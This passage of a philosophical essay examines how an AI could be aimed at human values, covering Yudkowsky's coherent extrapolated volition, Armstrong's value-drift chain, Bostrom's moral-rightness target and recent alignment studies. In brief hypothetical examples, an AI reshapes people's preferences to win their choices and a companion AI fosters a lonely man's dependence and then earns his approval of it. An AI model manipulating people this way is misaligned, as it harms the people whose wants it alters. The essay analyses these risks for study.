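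A more ambitious reason is that whole societies have chosen badly. An AI that gave the slaveholders of 1800 what they chose would have helped them keep their slaves. Yudkowsky thinks that some practices we consider normal may look just as bad to our descendants, and he wants the AI to identify them before we have continued them for centuries. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

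Yudkowsky argues that programmers who tried to write down the correct values themselves would leave most of them out. Suppose people's values are the sum of 245 components, and the programmers specify only ten. An AI that maximizes those ten will give up any amount of the other 235 for a small gain in the ten. It might protect everyone from harm and leave them no liberty, for example. And if the programmers got one of the ten wrong, the list would give the AI no reason to correct it.

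Choices are also poor evidence when the AI has influenced them. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. Even the wording of a question can change what people say they want, as it did with the disaster programmes. If designers judge a system by how often people choose what it offers, it can do well by changing what people want. With reflective endorsement, designers can ask whether the listener would approve of how he became a fan.

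### The clauses of the proposal

Yudkowsky calls the procedure for working out a volition a "dynamic". It would start from a detailed model of each person's mind and predict what she would want after certain changes, such as gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year, or growing up for another fifty years. He described the changes in a single sentence, which he admitted was poetic, and then explained it clause by clause.

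The clause "knew more" covers the case of Fred and the diamond. "Thought faster" applies to someone who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would prefer a simple method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear if she thought about it for another week. Yudkowsky lets this clause include thinking better too.

The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" matters more in another example, in which Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Fred will eventually stop believing in celestial beings, but his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he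 had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

The predicted horror is not enough to support this conclusion. If a man lost all affection for his brother, he might regret having lent him money, but that wouldn't show that he never really wanted to help. The conclusion also depends on the fact that Fred already wants to lose his hatred, and still wants to after learning that the myth was false. This partly answers Carlsmith's question about why a wish not to hate should outrank the hatred, since Fred ranks the wish higher by his own moral belief. But the clause would also help the man who thinks kindness is for weaklings to get rid of his own kindness, and CEV offers only the hope that few people are like him.

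People would also have "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky doesn't want to know what Fred would become alone in a padded cell, partly because other people help to make us kinder. Where the extrapolation doesn't converge, because humanity has yet to make some important decision, the AI should leave the options open. Where people's wishes conflict, the AI should consider how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a mild and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and settled preference of 10%.

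The remaining clauses concern the procedure itself. The AI should extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated", so before asking what Fred's volition is, it asks which of his desires he would want it to include. Yudkowsky calls this being consistent under reflection. Write *E* for a method of extrapolation and W(*E*) for the method that people would want after *E* had extrapolated them. The method is consistent if

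W(E) = E.

This is a fixed point, like the ones in the toy model of reflection, and there may be several. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting methods might lead to different end points, each best by its own criterion. He didn't much mind this as long as humanity ended up in a nice place to live, but each end point will presumably seem nice to the people who reach it.

Yudkowsky rules out one kind of circular definition. We can't find out what "flongy" means by asking how we would define it if we were flongier, because we would need the definition before we could start. But we can ask how we would define wisdom if we knew more and thought faster, then ask again using that definition, and continue until the answer stops changing. The last clause of CEV's definition, about interpretation, lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself. He therefore wanted CEV only as a starting point, and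 humanity might use it to choose something very different.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Predictions about what people would want can go wrong in different ways, and Yudkowsky gives provisional names to three of them.

- Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow and nothing more to be said, your volition about the banana is spread.
- Muddle is inconsistency. You would not want the banana if you got it, but if you didn't get it you would complain. Bykvist's example of the person who prefers marriage only while unmarried is muddle on a larger scale.
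- Distance is how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree, and at a medium distance you would agree after a long education. At a long distance you would find your own volition incomprehensible.

Getting the diamond is at a short distance for Fred, and sparing Steve is at a medium distance. Yudkowsky thinks that human helpers should keep to short distances, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too quick to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should not interfere further.

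Yudkowsky proposed that an AI acting on humanity's behalf should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it isn't a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. Preventing one narrow outcome leaves nearly every other future available, while steering towards one gives up all the others. Spread, muddle and distance should therefore weaken the case for bringing something about more quickly than the case for preventing it.

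This seems sensible, but it isn't always clear which category a case falls into. In 1800, someone could have described abolition as a drastic change that needed wide agreement, or slavery as a horror that a minority of extrapolated people could veto. Yudkowsky would presumably choose the second description, but nothing in the rule requires that choice. Within days of writing the essay, he had doubts too. If changing the rules required broad agreement, humanity might never escape a bad set chosen by the programmers, so he decided that this rule might not belong in the first version.

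He also wanted the AI to fail safely. If people's volitions turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

### Who gets a say, and who checks the result

Yudkowsky includes everyone alive in the extrapolation, partly so that people have no reason to fight over it. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build such an AI and cautious enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would never agree to implement the Qur'an, so they look for advice that he might accept and that they could also follow. They settle on extrapolating the volition of all humanity, expecting that everyone who knew enough would come to Islam, and Yudkowsky would follow the same advice while expecting a different result.

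The story is a good argument that rivals could agree on a procedure, but not that the procedure gives correct answers. Two captains can agree to toss a coin without thinking that it will favour the better team. The rivals can agree partly because each side is confident that its own convictions are the ones that are stable under reflection, so at least one side would be disappointed if humanity did converge.

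The result might also be horrible. Yudkowsky thought there was a real possibility that 80% of people would remain selfish after extrapolation and would let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent beings, since the majority would not be harmed. He still declined to include a bill of rights to prevent this. He argued that programmers who add exceptions until they like the outcome are imposing their own values, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

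Yudkowsky's safeguard is a person he calls the Last Judge, who might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers may switch the AI off but may not steer it. It is hard to say how the judge should decide. An abolitionist from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would be glad that slavery had ended, but he might be so disgusted by interracial marriage that he wondered whether abolition had been a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks any good future will contain something that horrifies us in the same way. A judge who applies present standards may therefore veto moral progress, while one who defers to the extrapolated people has nothing left to check. These two approaches are close to Ridge's from-now stability and each-stage stability, but the judge has to choose between them.

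Yudkowsky did not claim that CEV would have moral authority. He would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match its conclusions, and he would refuse to help with some things even if all of humanity coherently wanted them. In 2004, then, he was using stability under reflection to decide what a machine should do, not to define what is right.

### "Right" as the name of a computation

Four years later, in *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky connected rightness with reflection much more closely. He starts with a simple planning machine that saves children. A child is tied to a railway track. A switch will stop the train, a string will flip the switch, and a button will pull the string. The machine labels outcomes in which the child lives, passes the label back to the switch, the string and the button, and then presses the button. For this machine, "should" means "leads to the child living".

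People also apply "should" first to outcomes and then to the acts that cause them, but their "should" covers far more, including whether people survive, whether they are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice was done, and much else that nobody could write down. Yudkowsky also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them, so her present values only approximate what she means by "right", and she can be mistaken about it.

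He compares rightness to a remainder in arithmetic. If you divide 17 objects into groups of five, two are left over. Someone whose brain registered such remainders automatically, without her knowing how, might suppose that having a remainder of two was a physical property of the objects, like electric charge. She would be wrong, but the remainder would still be two. In the same way, moral judgements can be true even though goodness is not a physical property of any particle.

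The account also explains why Obert's pill, which would make him prefer murder, would not make murder right. There are two ways to understand the word:

- right(*person*, *act*), which takes a person, looks up her values, and applies them to the act.
- right(*act*), which applies one particular computation to the act, whoever is asking.

Yudkowsky holds that a pill making people want to murder would change what they do but not what is right. On the alternative view, the pill would make murder right for anyone who took it.

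Yudkowsky concludes that morality is objective but not universal. It is objective at least in the weaker sense, since nobody can make an act right by believing that it is. It isn't universal, because no argument would move a paperclip maximizer. If three people find a pie and one of them is a psychopath who insists on having all of it, Yudkowsky thinks that a fair division still gives each of them a third, and that a psychopath who rejects it just doesn't care about fairness.

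It is harder to decide whether this is stance-independence. Once the computation is fixed, its results don't vary with anyone's attitudes, but the speaker's attitudes, including her attitudes to arguments, determine which computation it is. The philosopher Richard Chappell has worried that the theory depends on rigid designation, which means using a word to pick out the same thing even when we talk about situations in which people or other things are different. "Eight" works this way, whereas "the number of planets" would pick out nine if there were nine planets. If "right" also works this way, we can't infer from the pill that killing would be permissible, but this doesn't explain why our computation deserves the word more than Clippy's does.

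The main objection concerns fundamental disagreement. Suppose Ruth and Tom disagree about which end of an egg to open, and still disagree once they know every fact and have heard every argument. If their computations differ, Ruth's "right" refers to hers and Tom's to his, so each says something true and neither contradicts the other. But they certainly seem to disagree about a single question. Ruth also seems able to wonder whether her own values, fully extrapolated, would be correct. On Yudkowsky's theory, this is like wondering whether four equals four, so the theory gives Ruth the same kind of immunity from error that Egan found in Blackburn's.

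A defender can say that humans probably share most of the computation because they share most of their psychology, so few of their disagreements are fundamental, and that nobody knows their own computation very well, which leaves plenty of room for doubt. Both points seem right, and they explain most moral argument. But they don't explain the thought that *all* of humanity's extrapolated values might be wrong, which a realist finds intelligible. Yudkowsky responds by asking what else there could be. He says that if a light in the sky told us to kill babies, we would still have to decide whether to obey it, and he thinks we should not.

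The two halves of the theory are also in some tension, because a fixed computation should give one answer, but the arguments that would move a person may depend on the order in which she hears them. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying that her ideal morality exists only to the extent that the extrapolation is coherent. The computation includes her standards for what counts as an argument, so the pill doesn't count. But Carlsmith's novel that turns altruists into egoists may or may not count. If a person's present standards don't settle that, her word "right" has no definite meaning in the cases where it matters.

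### Endorsing each step towards a bad end

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong doesn't trust even his own extrapolated volition. He imagines wanting to be more altruistic and becoming Armstrong 2, who values other people more. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards people and kinder to animals. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to favour people over animals and values all sentient creatures equally. Armstrong 4 finds sentience hard to define, so he extends his concern to all living things. Armstrong 5 finds life hard to define, so he extends his concern to everything worthwhile. Armstrong 6 decides that everything is worthwhile. Armstrong 7 notices that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, and concludes that the moral thing to do is to destroy all life and preserve what remains.

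Each version of Armstrong approves of the next, but the first is appalled by the last, Armstrong 7. Armstrong doesn't count it in favor of Armstrong 7's values that they developed from his own. He could probably be made to accept any values under torture, and nobody would think he should therefore hold them. If someone tells him that his wish to be more altruistic leads to Armstrong 7, he will take that as a reason to change the wish.

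The particular steps are not very convincing. A vague boundary doesn't imply that things on both sides of it matter equally, and someone who thought better at each stage would presumably notice this. But the moderate in the toy model made no such mistake and still reached an outlook she would have rejected, so Armstrong needs only a better example.

It is hard to say what rule would stop him. One commenter on Armstrong's post imagines showing the series to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks the commenter to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. He says he isn't smart enough and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI then asks which upgrades are safe.

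Other commenters suggest rules for the AI. It could simulate an argument between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7 and accept the later values only if Armstrong 1 is persuaded, but Armstrong 7 might be clever enough to persuade him of anything. The AI could refuse any change whose consequences the person now finds objectionable, but then a committed racist would stay racist. A compromise is to allow two or three steps at a time and continue only if the person at that point agrees. This limits how far anyone can drift between checks, although someone who agreed at every check could still reach Armstrong 7. Another commenter compares Armstrong to a man in the 18th century who refuses to give rights to black people because the next step would be to give them to women, which is a correct prediction but a bad reason to refuse.

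The false convergence that Armstrong describes in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* is a risk for CEV too, since people whose reflection led to bad values would be no more inclined to continue than people whose reflection led to good ones. Mistakes also make reflection more likely to stop early. Suppose someone is struggling to reconcile her belief in preserving cultures with her belief in individual freedom. If she drops one of them by accident, the conflict disappears, and her remaining values give her no reason to recover it. As a rough illustration, suppose reflection takes a hundred steps, each with a 1% chance of losing a given value. If lost values never return, the chance of still having it at the end is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a lost value had a 9% chance of returning at each step, the figure would be about 90%.

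He groups the possible remedies into four kinds. Designers could reduce the errors, specify the right values before they start, keep the result close to the starting point, or learn to recognize and avoid bad end points. As an example of the fourth, one of his readers suggests that resolving an inconsistency should never make a person's morality simpler, so that it grows like a body of law. This would block the accidental loss of freedom or culture. But another reader points out that it would also stop someone with different moral rules for different races from adopting one set for everybody, because that would make his morality simpler. A third wonders whether we should stop looking for an end point, since no society has ever reached one, and instead ask how we would like the process of change to go.

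### Aiming at what is morally right

If we worry that reflection could go wrong, we might leave it out and tell the AI to do what is right, an option Nick Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence* (2014). The programmers would not have to know what is right, because they would rely on the AI to find out, as they might rely on it to find a cure for a disease. This avoids some awkward choices in CEV, such as whose volitions to include and how much agreement to require. It also rules out the case in which extrapolated humanity wants something terrible, at least if the AI understands the instruction as intended.

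The instruction may have no content if there are no moral facts, so Bostrom suggests that the AI could fall back on CEV. There may also be moral facts we wouldn't like. If the right thing to do is to produce as much pleasure as possible, the AI might turn the whole accessible universe, including us, into the material that produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom observes that we could keep the Milky Way and lose only a tiny fraction of the value. He therefore considers a weaker goal, under which the AI does whichever morally permissible act humanity's CEV would prefer, and shuts down if moral realism is false. This goal would let us keep the galaxy only if doing so is morally permissible.

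| Target | If there are stance-independent moral truths | If there are none |
|---|---|---|
| What people choose now | The AI follows them only where people already do | People get what they choose, including things they would regret |
| CEV | The AI follows those that extrapolated people would accept and care about | The AI acts on whatever wishes people would share |
| Moral rightness | The AI follows them, even if we would hate the result | The AI has nothing to aim at and needs a fallback |
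| CEV within what is permissible | The AI picks the permissible act that extrapolated people prefer | The AI shuts down |

Yudkowsky thought that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would also work if moral realism is true, because extrapolated people would accept any moral argument so clear that every open-minded person would have to accept it, and CEV would then act on it. This works only for moral truths that people can recognize and that would then motivate them. Suppose it is wrong to eat animals, and after any amount of reflection most people would admit this but still want to eat them. CEV would probably let them, while an AI that aimed at moral rightness would not.

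The two right-hand cells for CEV and moral rightness also rest on the assumption that moral truths must be stance-independent to count, which a constructivist would reject. If what is right is whatever people would endorse after the right kind of reflection, an AI told to do what is right has to work out what they would endorse, and Bostrom's target becomes something like Yudkowsky's. So the choice between the two targets matters most to people who think the definition reading might be false. For them, choosing moral rightness means betting that there is a moral truth and that a machine could find it without being guided by our values. Caligula is a reason to doubt that a machine could, since he had all the ordinary facts and was perfectly consistent, and neither helped him find it.

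### Smaller versions

Researchers have tested smaller uses of reflective endorsement, though no one has tried to compute humanity's extrapolated volition. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a language model interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive questions, including one about abortion. The model summarized the values behind each person's answer. Participants then read stories about someone who had moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. When enough participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values, and they called the result a moral graph. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

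These figures are high for a question about abortion, but they measure satisfaction with the process, and people can be satisfied with a process that reaches the wrong answer. The graph is also open to Armstrong's objection. Participants may agree that it is wise to move from one value to a second, and from the second to a third, even though nobody has considered the move from the first to the third. This is probably harmless when the paths are short and the values are familiar, and the researchers could ask participants about the direct move.

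Matthew Brophy, in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), applies Rawls's method to the training of language models. In one common approach, developers write a list of principles and have a model use them to criticize and revise its own answers. Brophy argues that wide reflective equilibrium would describe this process well if developers also revised the principles when they led to answers that people rejected on reflection. The comparison is helpful because it makes the principles open to correction. The method's limits also apply, since principles and answers can fit together perfectly and both be bad.

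Kanwal and Tran move further from the idea of a fixed target. They argue that human preferences have layers, including passing wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values, and that people form all of these partly by interacting with the world, including AI systems. In their model, an AI's actions change both the world and the person who will judge it. They therefore want designers to control how an AI influences a person's preferences over time, instead of inferring and satisfying those preferences. The changes should be coherent and grounded in good evidence, the person should endorse them on reflection, and the AI should not manipulate her or leave her less able to act for herself.

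It makes sense that endorsement is only one item on this list. Suppose a lonely man spends a year talking to an AI companion and gradually loses interest in meeting people. At the end, he may say that he is happier and endorses the change, even though he might have been horrified if someone had described it to him at the beginning. A rule based only on his final judgment would reward the companion for producing his approval along with his dependence. The conditions about evidence and manipulation are supposed to exclude this, but designers have to decide what counts as manipulation without relying on what he says afterwards.

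Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense and deliberately leaves their metaethical status open. If those words refer to an objective or universal truth, or to a privileged human consensus, then that is what Anthropic means by them. The constitution allows that ethics may depend more on culture or attitudes than this. Anthropic also wants Claude's ethics to stay grounded in values and forms of growth that deep strands of the human ethical tradition would recognize and endorse.

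This approach comes closer to Bostrom's target if there are objective values and closer to Yudkowsky's if there are not, with the advantage that nobody has to know which is true. But "would endorse" doesn't specify who endorses the values, or when. People who read Claude's answers today can compare them only with values they already hold. They could dislike a change in its ethics that their descendants would have welcomed, just as an abolitionist might dislike some of the values of the year 2000.
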